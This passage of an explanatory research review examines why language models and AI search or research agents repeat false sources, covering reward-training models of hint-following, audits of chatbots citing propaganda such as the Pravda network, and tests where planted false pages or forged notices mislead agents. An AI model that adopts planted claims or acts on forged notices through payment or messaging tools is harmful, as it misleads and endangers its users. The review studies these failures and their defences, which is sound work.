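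This evidence is about models obeying stray instructions rather than repeating false claims. It also doesn't show that rewards for helpfulness caused the decline, because the models differed in size and Su and colleagues didn't compare them before and after later training. The successful retraining is more informative because it shows that rewards can change how a model treats the text it receives.

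### A reward for following hints

Guo and colleagues calculated what would happen if training simply rewarded a model for giving a suggested answer. Their calculation could explain why a hint from a professor or a dog added a roughly constant amount to an answer's log-odds.

Suppose the model receives a reward *R* whenever it gives the hinted answer. Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from the original, so that training doesn't damage its other abilities. The penalty is a weight *β* multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the original's.

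Let *p₀* be the original probability of the hinted answer and *p* the probability after training. Changing the proportions among the other answers would increase the penalty without earning any reward, so the best solution leaves them alone, and we can treat all the other answers as one. Training then tries to maximise

*R × p − β × [p log(p/p₀) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−p₀))]*

The best *p* is where a small further increase would gain as much reward as it costs in penalty. Taking the derivative with respect to *p* and setting it to zero gives

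*R = β × [log(p/(1−p)) − log(p₀/(1−p₀))]*

The expression in square brackets is the change in log-odds, so

*change in log-odds = R/β*

With a reward of 1 and a penalty weight of 0.6, the log-odds rise by about 1.67, which multiplies the odds by 5.3. A hinted answer that started at 25% would end at 64%. The increase in log-odds doesn't depend on the answer's starting probability or on who gave the hint, as long as the reward is the same.

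#### From the formula to a trained model

The formula compares a model before and after training, with the hint present both times. Guo and colleagues' experiments on Qwen and Gemma instead compared the trained model with and without the hint. They connect the two with

*shift caused by the hint = A + B − C*

*A* is how much the hint already shifted the answer's log-odds before reward training. *B* is how much training raised those log-odds when the hint was present, and *C* is how much training changed them when there was no hint.

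For example, suppose an answer's log-odds start at −1.1 without the hint and −0.6 with it, so *A* is 0.5. Training raises the log-odds with the hint to 1.0, making *B* 1.6, and the log-odds without the hint to −0.9, making *C* 0.2. The hint now raises the log-odds from −0.9 to 1.0, a shift of 1.9, which equals 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.2.

If training reaches the best solution, *B* equals *R/β* for every source. *A* can still be larger for a professor than for a dog, so the trained model may rank its sources sensibly but follow all of them too much.

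#### A test on a small transformer

Guo and colleagues couldn't measure *A*, *B* and *C* in Qwen and Gemma because they didn't have the necessary checkpoints (versions of the models saved during training). They built a three-layer transformer instead and gave it 800 artificial questions, each with four possible answers. Hints came from a weak source, which carried no information, and a strong source, which was right about 47.5% of the time.

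In the first stage, the model learned to give each source the right weight, which in the main version was a log-odds shift of 0 for the weak source and 1 for the strong one. In the second stage, Guo and colleagues rewarded it equally for giving the answer hinted by either source. After 5,000 training updates, hints from the weak source caused a substantial positive shift even though they still carried no information, while the strong source continued to have more influence.

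Training also changed the model's answers to questions without hints, even though the second stage included no such questions. This drift made the same questions seem easy to influence whichever source gave the hint. Across questions, the shifts from the two sources correlated at about 0.8, which fell to 0.32 when Guo and colleagues removed the drift's effect by adding *C* back. In the real models, too, the professor, the friend and the dog tended to influence the same questions.

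That resemblance is weak evidence about how the real models came to behave this way. Guo and colleagues chose to analyse the model after 5,000 updates because its results resembled those of the language models. They also built in a reward for following useless hints, whereas real training often rewards correct answers too. They write that the process is a possible mechanism, but that the experiment doesn't establish it as the cause. A developer with checkpoints from before and after reward training could measure the three quantities directly.

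### The document as part of the request

People usually supply a document because they want the reader to use it. If a colleague hands over a page and asks how large the institute's budget is, the question often means "What budget does this page give?" A model that answers from the page may have understood the request correctly, even if the figure is wrong.

Minder and colleagues give an example in which the right use of a document changes within one conversation. A user pastes in a newspaper opinion piece and asks for its main argument, which the model should take from the article. The user then asks for criticisms of the argument, and the model should now draw more on its own knowledge. Because the article hasn't changed, the model can tell only from the question how far to rely on it.

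Several results suggest that models respond to such cues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost always followed a user's false sentence when the prompt gave no guidance, but rarely did when Jeripity Venkata told them to use their own knowledge. The large effects of wording in Fouilhé and colleagues' study also suggest this, though some of those wordings differed in ways that seem unrelated to what the user wants.

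In a few of the reasoning traces that Guo and colleagues selected, models also look for a purpose behind a hint. Gemma accepted a dog's answer to a geometry question as "implying a subtle mathematical context we are missing". In another trace, it decided its task was to choose the letter the malicious actor believed was correct.

Convention is a weaker explanation for repeating the sources when the prompt includes instructions on how to treat them, as it did in the SMeL Test and in Guo and colleagues' test with an untrusted excerpt. A reader who understood the warning about the excerpt would have no reason to think the user wanted the excerpt's answer.

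### Why one source and two sources give different results

The reward formula offers a simple explanation of the SMeL contrast, although Guo and colleagues didn't apply it to rival documents. If later training rewards any answer found in the supplied text equally and gives no reward for "I don't know", it multiplies the weight of every answer from a document by the same amount. Abstention then becomes much less likely, but the model's preference between two documents stays the same.

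The table shows an example with invented starting probabilities (in per cent) and *R/β* set to 5, which multiplies the weight of each document's answer by about 148.

| Documents supplied | Stage | Britannica's figure | Fan fiction's figure | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction only | Before reward | – | 10 | 90 |
| Fan fiction only | After reward | – | 94 | 6 |
| Both | Before reward | 45 | 5 | 50 |
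| Both | After reward | 89 | 10 | 1 |

The model prefers Britannica by nine to one both before and after the reward. But when the only document is a piece of fan fiction, the model usually abstains before the reward and repeats the document 94% of the time afterward.

The conversational explanation also predicts both results. A user who supplies one relevant document seems to want an answer based on it, but if they supply two conflicting documents and mention source quality, they seem to want an answer based on the better source.

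Pretraining on unlabelled text should lead models to copy from a single source, but it shouldn't make them so good at choosing between two, since they rarely learn from conflicting documents side by side. Differences in style may have been enough to separate Britannica from fan fiction. Copying circuits should also lead models to repeat a single source, but with two documents they can raise the probability of both figures, so the model needs some other signal to choose the better source. If the model relied on copying alone, repetition and position would affect its answer more than quality, as happened in some of the experiments with conflicting documents.

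Clearly telling a model to disregard a document helps to separate the conversational explanation from the reward explanation. If the model uses the document only because the prompt implies that the user wants it used, the instruction should remove nearly all of the document's influence. If training has made the model favour any supplied answer, some influence should remain. About half remained in the two very small models that Guo and colleagues tested, but little remained in Jeripity Venkata's test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Conversational convention may therefore explain more of the repetition in large models than in small ones.

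## How often do search products and research agents repeat false pages?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the documents the model read. Search products and research agents find their own, so how often they repeat a false page also depends on how often they find one. In audits from 2025 and 2026, leading chatbots repeated known false claims in 5% to 35% of answers, far below the 99% that some models reached in the SMeL Test when given only one poor source. Because the auditors deliberately asked about false claims, these rates don't apply to everyday questions.

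### Glue, rocks and three kinds of failure

Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, made some well-known early errors in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quotes one that recommended stirring an eighth of a cup of "non-toxic glue" into pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. Another recommended eating rocks for their minerals, apparently because of an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

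Google explained in *AI Overviews*, its blog post about the errors, that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and that few web pages took the question seriously. Google called this a data void, meaning a subject with little good material about it. Google also said that the satire had appeared on the website of a geological software company, and that the Overview linked to that site (quoted in Hypertext, 2024).

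The answer about rocks went wrong at three stages. First, the search returned a joke because it had little else to return. The model then presented the joke as advice. Finally, the weakness of the source was harder to see because the citation linked to a geology company, which looks more respectable than The Onion. An auditor who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the search found nothing better or the model ignored a better page.

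Good retrieval doesn't prevent the other failures. Google stopped showing Overviews for the searches that had produced the glue advice, but 9to5Google reports that the advice came back when people searched for "how much glue to add to pizza". This time the search had found reputable news articles about the original mistake, and the model repeated the error they reported.

### Chatbots and known false claims

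NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests the leading chatbots on false claims it has already debunked. Its analysts present each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to produce misinformation. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots repeated the false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

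Part of that rise came from chatbots answering questions they used to decline. Their non-response rate fell from 31% to zero as they gained web search. If we leave out the non-responses, the share of false answers rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, a much smaller increase. Answers that debunked the claim also rose, from 51% to 65% of all responses. Web search seems to have made the chatbots more likely both to spread a false claim and to correct one, although their makers changed much else about them that year.

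The rate of repeating false claims varied widely between products. The Decoder gives rates of 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini in August 2025. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* lists 40% for ChatGPT and Meta AI, 57% for Inflection's Pi, and 47% for Perplexity, which had debunked every claim a year earlier.

These rates are consistent with about 30 answers per product, so a chatbot that repeated one more false claim in all three phrasings would score 10 points worse. The average for all the chatbots also varies a lot between rounds. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put it at 20%, a month before it reached 35%, and NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put it at more than 28% in January 2026. The claims come from current news, and some are probably easier to debunk than others, so the figures don't show a clear trend.

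#### Chatbots against ordinary search

Chatbots did better in a July 2026 test reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The American broadcaster and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025. They asked six chatbots with web access about each story twice, once neutrally and once as though it were true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when Russia had in fact shelled it. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

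NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Some of the quarter of answers that failed this test were therefore muddled rather than plain repetitions of the claim. NPR also left out requests to produce misinformation, so its result isn't directly comparable with NewsGuard's regular tests.

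NPR put the same questions to ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story uncritically, and an AI answer as a failure if it did not challenge the story in any way. By these measures, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of theirs, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

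This comparison gives some evidence about where the errors arise. The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them. If the chatbots found bad pages at a similar rate but still gave better answers, they must have discounted some of those pages. This evidence is indirect because a chatbot may read pages that it doesn't cite. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT openly discounted its sources, noting that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

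Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. Those sources may have caused the errors, or reliable coverage may have been scarcer for the stories it got wrong.

When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published such a report. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine's branding. Meta AI did add that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

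Google objected to NPR's method, saying that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context. The rarity of the queries does affect how often users meet these errors, but someone who has just seen a false story is likely to ask about it. OpenAI referred NPR to its Model Spec, and Anthropic said that it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed or sources conflict. Both replies describe what the companies intend, not how often their models succeed.

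Models can still give misinformation about a false claim after a correction has been published. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models gave it misinformation about false claims circulating online, both before and after it had written about them.

### Errors in answers about the news

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a study of chatbots' answers to news questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that 81% of the 2,709 answers, which covered 14 languages, had some kind of issue. Reports on chatbots and false claims often cite this study, but it measured a broader range of problems.

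The EBU and BBC found a significant issue in 45% of answers. The most common issue was poor sourcing, which affected 31% of answers and includes cases where an assistant attributes to a broadcaster an incorrect claim it never made. Gemini had a significant sourcing issue in 72% of its answers, while every other assistant was below 25%. About a fifth of all answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details.

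The 45% and 31% figures don't measure how often false pages are repeated. Repetition means accurately passing on a false report, but many of these answers distorted a sound one. The closest cases in the study are the answers that, according to ASIS International, presented opinion or satire as fact. The study detects citation failures better, because the journalists could compare an answer with the coverage it cited. Its figures are more than a year old, though the EBU was still campaigning with them in July 2026, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows.

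A missing citation can hide a weak source as effectively as a wrong citation can. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. A small fraction of those claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has very few human readers. One of its English sites had 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard argued in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network's real audience is AI systems and that its strategy of targeting them was working.

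Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little support for this. They think chatbots cite Pravda pages mainly on subjects that lack good sources. The two sides ran their tests within a few months of each other.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each phrased three ways | 13 prompts, each entered eight times per chatbot |
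| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated the claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda page | 12% | 8% |

The two sides report fairly similar rates of chatbots linking to Pravda pages, but their rates of chatbots repeating the claims differ by a factor of almost seven.

#### Why the repetition rates differ

A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a user who wanted misinformation, and some of them included instructions for getting round a chatbot's safeguards. Suppose the chatbots repeated the false claim in 80% of their answers to those 150 prompts and in 10% of the other 300 answers. That would make 150 false answers out of 450, or 33%, almost exactly the rate NewsGuard reported. The real split may be quite different, but the example shows that the overall rate can be high even when the rate for ordinary users is low.

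Leading questions also affect how often chatbots repeat false claims. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots explained a ban that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked *whether* he had banned it, and none of the answers linked to Pravda, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025).

The scoring differed too. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard's stricter rule has some merit, because Meta AI's caveat came so late in the example above. NewsGuard also tested several less popular chatbots, and rates vary greatly between products. Even among the four that Alyukov and colleagues tested, Gemini repeated the claims in 13.5% of answers, and Copilot and Grok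 in as few as 3.8%.

Timing may also account for some of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on April 22, 2025, about seven weeks after NewsGuard's report drew attention to these claims. In an informal test that November, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's examples and linked to fact-checkers. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported that chatbots repeated Pravda claims or failed to respond 24% of the time, down from 52% on the same measure in March.

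#### Are missing sources the cause?

Alyukov and colleagues base their explanation on which prompts produced links to Pravda. Five of their prompts came from NewsGuard, five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and three concerned broad claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 14 were to NewsGuard's prompts, 20 were to those matching obscure stories, and none were to those about widely debunked claims.

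We would expect this pattern if chatbots link to Pravda when they can find nothing better, but almost all the links came from Copilot, so the pattern mostly describes one product. The obscure prompts also shared names and details with the Pravda stories, so a search engine might have ranked those stories highly even if good coverage had existed.

Other evidence suggests that a lack of reliable sources matters. The pages that Guerra, Jobe and colleagues published on subjects with little coverage appeared in chatbots' answers. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools are inaccurate more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones, according to NPR.

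But missing sources and deliberate manipulation can both contribute. A network that publishes millions of articles will be the main source on many subjects that nobody else covers, and Lawfare describes disinformation exploiting these gaps, known as data voids. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void on purpose.

The word "grooming" is confusing because it can refer to training as well as search. NewsGuard's links show that chatbots retrieved Pravda pages, but they don't show that the chatbots learned the claims in training. That is possible, since DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found Pravda content in Common Crawl, a widely used archive of web pages. A model that learned a claim this way could repeat it without retrieving anything, and an audit of its answers would not reveal the claim's source.

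#### Links without warnings

Chatbot answers often rejected a claim but still gave its source some credibility. Only 4 of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support the false claim. Of the other 30, one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". A reader of those answers would not have learned how unreliable the page was, even though the models had partly discounted it.

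The newsletter Marcus on AI reports that GPT-4o and o3 both cited Pravda's pages, even though both could state that Pravda is unreliable. The same gap between knowing and acting appeared in the reasoning traces.

Audits that count links to known propaganda sites also miss much of the propaganda that search engines return. For *SWARM* (2026), trained coders checked whether each of 2,183 search results in nine languages supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the pages that did, because mainstream sites carried such content too. The real share of answers that draw on this material could therefore be higher than 8% or 12%.

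The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* reports that almost one in five answers cited Russian state-controlled outlets. This measures which sources the chatbots retrieved and displayed, but it doesn't prove that the answers were false, because an answer can cite a state outlet to report the Russian government's position.

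### One false page in a research agent's search

A research agent is a model that plans its own searches, reads what it finds and writes an answer or report. Auditors can't control what the open web contains, so some researchers have built artificial search environments where they know which pages are false.

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) used GPT-5 to generate 15,476 articles on 77 invented websites, some reliable and some not. They asked six OpenAI models 587 questions about these invented worlds. In half the trials, they put one extra false article at the top of the first search results. The models could still run further searches and read everything else. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the four stronger models.

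| Model | Normal search | False article ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 |
| o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 |

A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions were answerable. The models barely searched more when the false article was present, and their stated confidence stayed high. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls per question with the false article, compared with 6.45 in a normal search.

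o3's result looks very different from its performance in the SMeL Test, where it nearly always chose the better of two contradictory sources. In that test, both figures were already in the context window. Here, no single reliable article contained the complete answer, so the model had to piece it together from several, while the false article covered the same topic in convincing detail. The agents may have failed because copying the false answer took much less work than assembling the true one.

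The scores count every wrong answer, including those where a model gave up, so they aren't exact repetition rates. The models are also old, and some newer ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted the false recommendations that Chen, Ren and colleagues planted.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents trust the top result too much, but they tested only the top position. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) later added false documents at the front, at the back or throughout a list of search results. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2%, 64.5% and 65.5% of reports, respectively. Position hardly mattered, which casts doubt on Shah and Ozgur's explanation.

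#### Separating finding from believing

Zhu and colleagues gave agents 100 research tasks and invented one false conclusion for each. One task asked how to model an electric field around a catalyst, and its false documents claimed that a chemistry program had a new command for this, which 92% of research groups already used. A report could quote the false conclusion or express doubt about it, and counted as a failure only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own. No report reached the false conclusion when there were no false documents, but 54.7% did when one was available.

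They tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models. Because they logged the searches, they could separate retrieval from the failure to discount:

*adoption overall = share of tasks where the agent retrieved a false document × share of those where it adopted the conclusion*

For WebThinker with the model Intern-S1-Pro, this is 0.72 × 0.764, or 55%. The table lists the percentages for runs with up to three false documents.

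| Agent and model | Retrieved a false document | Adopted the conclusion once retrieved | Adopted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro | 72 | 76 | 55 |
| WebThinker, Qwen3.5-397B | 98 | 51 | 50 |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92 | 65 | 60 |
| DeerFlow, Intern-S1-Pro | 94 | 81 | 76 |
| DeerFlow, Qwen3.5-397B | 97 | 62 | 60 |
| DeerFlow, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96 | 68 | 65 |

The retrieval rates are a poor guide to how often agents would find false documents on the open web, because Zhu and colleagues wrote the documents to match the tasks and placed them in the agents' search pool. The more informative middle column shows that once an agent had found a false document, it adopted the document's conclusion in at least half of the tasks.

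The same three models could identify these documents as false when asked to check them. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if those three models and two others, all with search tools, had classified it as misleading. As with the impossible statistics in workplace chats, the models could find the problem on request but often didn't check for it while doing another task.

The agents adopted the false conclusion in 61% of reports when the text was styled as a research paper, compared with 37.5% when it was styled as social media posts. Attributing the papers to a low-authority publisher instead of a prestigious institution lowered the rate from 61% to 46%.

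Reports adopted the false documents' conclusion most often when the agent found those documents late. The rate was 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search and 85.5% when they appeared only in the last search before the agent wrote its report. An agent that sees a false claim early may later find evidence against it or lose track of it among later notes.

Zhu and colleagues also tested Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial research agent. They couldn't alter its web search, so they supplied the false documents as local files and left the search on. The test therefore measures only whether the agent discounts false documents it already has, not whether it would retrieve them. The agent adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one false document and 54% when given three.

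The publisher affected Gemini much more than it affected the open-source agents. Gemini's rate was 54% when the three documents came from prestigious institutions and 8% when they came from low-authority ones, such as an enthusiasts' forum. The prestigious institutions were invented too, so an agent that judges a document by its publisher is still easy to mislead with an impressive name.

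## What reduces the repetition, and what does more distrust cost?

Leaving a bad document out works better than telling the model to be careful with it, as long as something can identify the document as bad. Most remedies are limited by the need to identify bad documents, whether they act during the search, during the answer, or in between. Many also make a model reject good documents, which can cause more errors than repeating the bad ones did.

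### Before the model reads

The simplest filter removes duplicates, so that repeating a claim gives it no extra weight. Schuster and colleagues point out that this would have worked on the identical tables in their test, but a real system should also account for who published each copy. If an anonymous user and a government agency post the same table, deleting the agency's copy removes the best reason to believe the table.

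A system can also score each document for credibility and leave out those below a threshold. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models four Wikipedia passages per question and a false passage written by GPT-3.5. The false passage cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy on trivia questions from 64% to 37%. Removing the passages that GPT-3.5 scored low brought accuracy back up to 58%. GPT-3.5 was judging false passages it had written itself, so the filter might do better or worse on human writing.

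One false sentence can spoil an otherwise good page, so Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, score individual claims. A language model splits each document into statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Eiffel Tower, opened in, 1899". An evaluator model then considers whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation holds, and gives the statement a credibility score from 0 to 10. The system ranks the statements by

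*reliability = α × relevance to the question + (1−α) × credibility*

where α sets the balance between the two. It builds its answer from the top-ranked statements.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on questions that require facts from several documents. Llama 3 8B answered 50% of one set correctly without a false document and 19% with one. ReliableRAG raised the 19% to 40%, while simply removing documents with low credibility scores raised it to 39%. With perfect credibility scores, ReliableRAG reached 53%. Better scores therefore improved accuracy much more than using ReliableRAG instead of removing documents.

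In practice, the scores are never perfect. The evaluator has to rely on its own parametric knowledge, so it can reject a false opening date for the Eiffel Tower but can't judge how many postcards a kiosk sold. It might even give a real agency founded last month a low score because the name wasn't in its training data. This kind of filter is weakest on unfamiliar facts, which models also can't check for themselves.

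A small test suggests that removing every false passage would still leave many errors when the search is poor. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) added three passages to each of 74 questions that GPT-4o could answer unaided. GPT-4o lost 57% of its correct answers when all three passages were false, 46% when two were, 42% when one was, and 38% when none were. The passages that weren't false came from an automatic search of Wikipedia, so some were probably incomplete or irrelevant.

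A system can also keep all the documents but run the model separately on each one and take the majority answer. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a similar arrangement in which one of three copies of a model had read a false passage. A vote among three independent answers did at least as well as letting the copies debate first, and 7 to 12 points better on moral questions. When two or all three copies had read the false passage, debate usually did better than the independent vote. Voting also multiplies the computation required, and anyone who can fill the search results with false pages can determine the majority answer.

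### In the prompt

A developer can write each document's credibility score next to it for the model to use. When the scores were fully accurate, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the trivia questions from 37% to 54% in Deng and colleagues' test, but it barely helped Qwen1.5 7B and made Llama 2 13B worse. When GPT-3.5 assigned the scores, removing the low-scoring documents worked better than labelling them in all six comparisons. The models tested are small and old, and several newer ones respond better to stated reliability. But a label that gives only a site's name doesn't include how reliable the site is, so that information still has to come from the model.

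General instructions to be careful have mixed effects, and even after a warning to distrust a named document, the model is often still partly influenced by it. Making the model judge the source before it does anything else is more promising. For *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and changed schedules, and paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. A user asked the assistant to deal with the notice using simulated payment, messaging and calendar tools. An assistant that acts on a false notice goes further than one that repeats a false claim, but it makes the same mistake of treating false information as true.

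Asking the model to rate the notice's credibility first reduced harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average across five models. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 48% to 29%. But the assistants still acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had just rated untrustworthy, depending on the model. Kanaan and colleagues also showed the models examples of misleading texts with refutations, but this worked no better than a simple warning.

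Allowing a model to abstain helps only if it does so when it should. In *FaithEval*, a benchmark of how closely models stick to supplied text, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) removed the answer from about 2,400 passages and told models to reply "unknown" if the answer was missing. The 18 models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored 14 to 68 points lower than on the original passages. Phi-3 medium, a Microsoft model, fell from 76% to 7%. This should have been easier than the SMeL Test's lone-source task, because the passage contained no answer to repeat.

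The same models were better at reporting a contradiction when instructed to reply "conflict" if they found one. OpenAI's GPT-4 models averaged 89%. But the instruction reduced accuracy on ordinary passages, from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o, presumably because the models sometimes reported conflicts that weren't there.

Letting the model name its source may be the easiest change to a prompt, since GPT-5.2 mentioned conflicts more often when it could write more than the answer. A developer who wants short answers could ask for a figure and its source in one line.

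### Inside the model

CrAM, short for credibility-aware attention modification, reduces the attention that a model pays to poor documents. It changes some of the model's attention heads and needs no further training. Deng and colleagues use three steps:

1. On 100 practice questions, each with one false document, they measure the probability of the false answer. They then block one head from attending to that document and measure again. The size of the drop shows how much the head contributes to the error.
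2. They rank the heads by this drop and use another 100 questions to decide how many of the top ones to change.
3. For a new question, they reduce the chosen heads' attention to each document according to its credibility score.

The third step first rescales the scores so that the worst document gets 0 and the best gets 1:

*weight = (document's score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)*

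Suppose three documents score 10, 7 and 1, so CrAM gives them weights of 1, 0.67 and 0. If a head gives each document 20% of its attention and the rest of the prompt 40%, multiplying the documents' shares by their weights leaves 20%, 13% and 0%, with the rest of the prompt still at 40%. CrAM then scales these up to total 100%, giving about 27%, 18%, 0% and 55%. The third document no longer has any influence through that head, but it can still have some through heads that CrAM didn't change.

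The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy, in per cent, when GPT-3.5 supplied the scores.

| Treatment | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Four good documents only | 64 | 33 |
| False document added, no remedy | 37 | 16 |
| Scores written in the prompt | 50 | 24 |
| Low-scoring documents removed | 58 | 27 |
| CrAM | 62 | 31 |

CrAM did best here, but it depends on credibility scores from elsewhere. Only people with access to a model's weights can use it, which excludes customers of Claude or GPT. Some of the false passages also mentioned the right answer while denying it, such as one stating that Einstein, not Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. Deng and colleagues think this explains why results with CrAM were sometimes better than with good documents alone.

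The gain over simply removing documents may not appear in other tests. When Jiang and colleagues tested CrAM with model-generated scores on questions that needed several facts, it did worse than removal in seven of nine comparisons. Each group found its own method best, so a test by researchers with no method to promote would be more convincing.

The rescaling causes a further problem because it only compares documents with each other. If three good documents score 10, 9 and 8, the last gets a weight of 0, just like the false document in the example. If there is only one document, the highest and lowest scores are equal and the formula divides by zero. CrAM therefore doesn't solve the lone-source problem, where models do worst.

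### In training

Schuster and colleagues trained a model to ignore repetition by using the original model as a teacher. The teacher sees two conflicting tables, each shown once. The student, a copy of the same model, sees either that prompt or one in which one of the tables appears twice, and learns to match the teacher's answer in both cases. Training minimises

*0.2 × (gap on the plain prompt) + 0.8 × (gap on the repeated prompt)*

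where each gap is the KL divergence between the student's answer probabilities and the teacher's probabilities on the *plain* prompt. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences between sources. The second penalises it for changing its answer when a table is repeated.

They trained Gemma 3 4B on tables from newspapers and named people, then tested it on tables from government agencies and social media users. Before training, repetition moved the model's preference by 45.9 percentage points when a government table competed with one that had no source. After training, repetition moved it by 9.6 points, a reduction of 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. When the competing table came from a social media user, the repetition effect fell by 78.3% and the preference for the government grew slightly.

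These results combine the training with a prompt about source credibility, so training alone doesn't account for all of the improvement. They also come from one small model choosing between two answers. The method keeps the teacher's preferences whether or not they are sensible, so a model that trusts an invented government agency will keep trusting it.

Training a model only to resist persuasion can also make it reject corrections. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), this training reduced the rate at which models adopted misinformation by 46 points on average. But in a test where half of the arguments were for the right answer, one model trained this way got 65% right when the argument was for a wrong answer and only 22% when it was for the right one. When the same model was trained only to accept persuasion, it got 21% and 63%. Overall accuracy was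 similar, at 44% and 42%, so one-sided training mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. Training on both kinds of example did better.

Kanaan and colleagues also used both kinds, pairing 249 false notices with refusals and 249 genuine ones with the right action. The training made two models less likely to act on real scams and false claims that they hadn't seen before. The protection was weaker when the researchers didn't ask for a credibility rating first. The models differed in how many legitimate actions they stopped taking.

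Another proposal, from *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025), is to devote 5% to 10% of the fine-tuning text to fact-checked false claims, each marked as false and paired with correct information. The correction is probably essential, because warnings alone made almost no difference to the results of fine-tuning in the Negation Neglect experiments.

Developers could also label every pretraining document with its web address. A model might then learn which sites' claims tend to agree with the rest of its training data. The benefit for a current assistant is unknown. Negation Neglect gives some reason for doubt here too, because labelling documents as fiction didn't stop a model from learning their claims as fact, though pretraining offers far more examples from which to learn what a label means. Developers would also have to train a new model from scratch, and the labels wouldn't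 expose an error on a reputable site.

### In the answer

A system that can detect a conflict can also show it to the user. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate three scores for a retrieved passage: how well it fits the question's topic, how factually consistent it appears, and how likely the model is to know the answer unaided. They call the system transparent, but it gives the scores to the model as extra input and doesn't show them to the user. A designer could display them, since the conflict scores agreed fairly well with human judgements on 300 questions (a correlation of 0.69).

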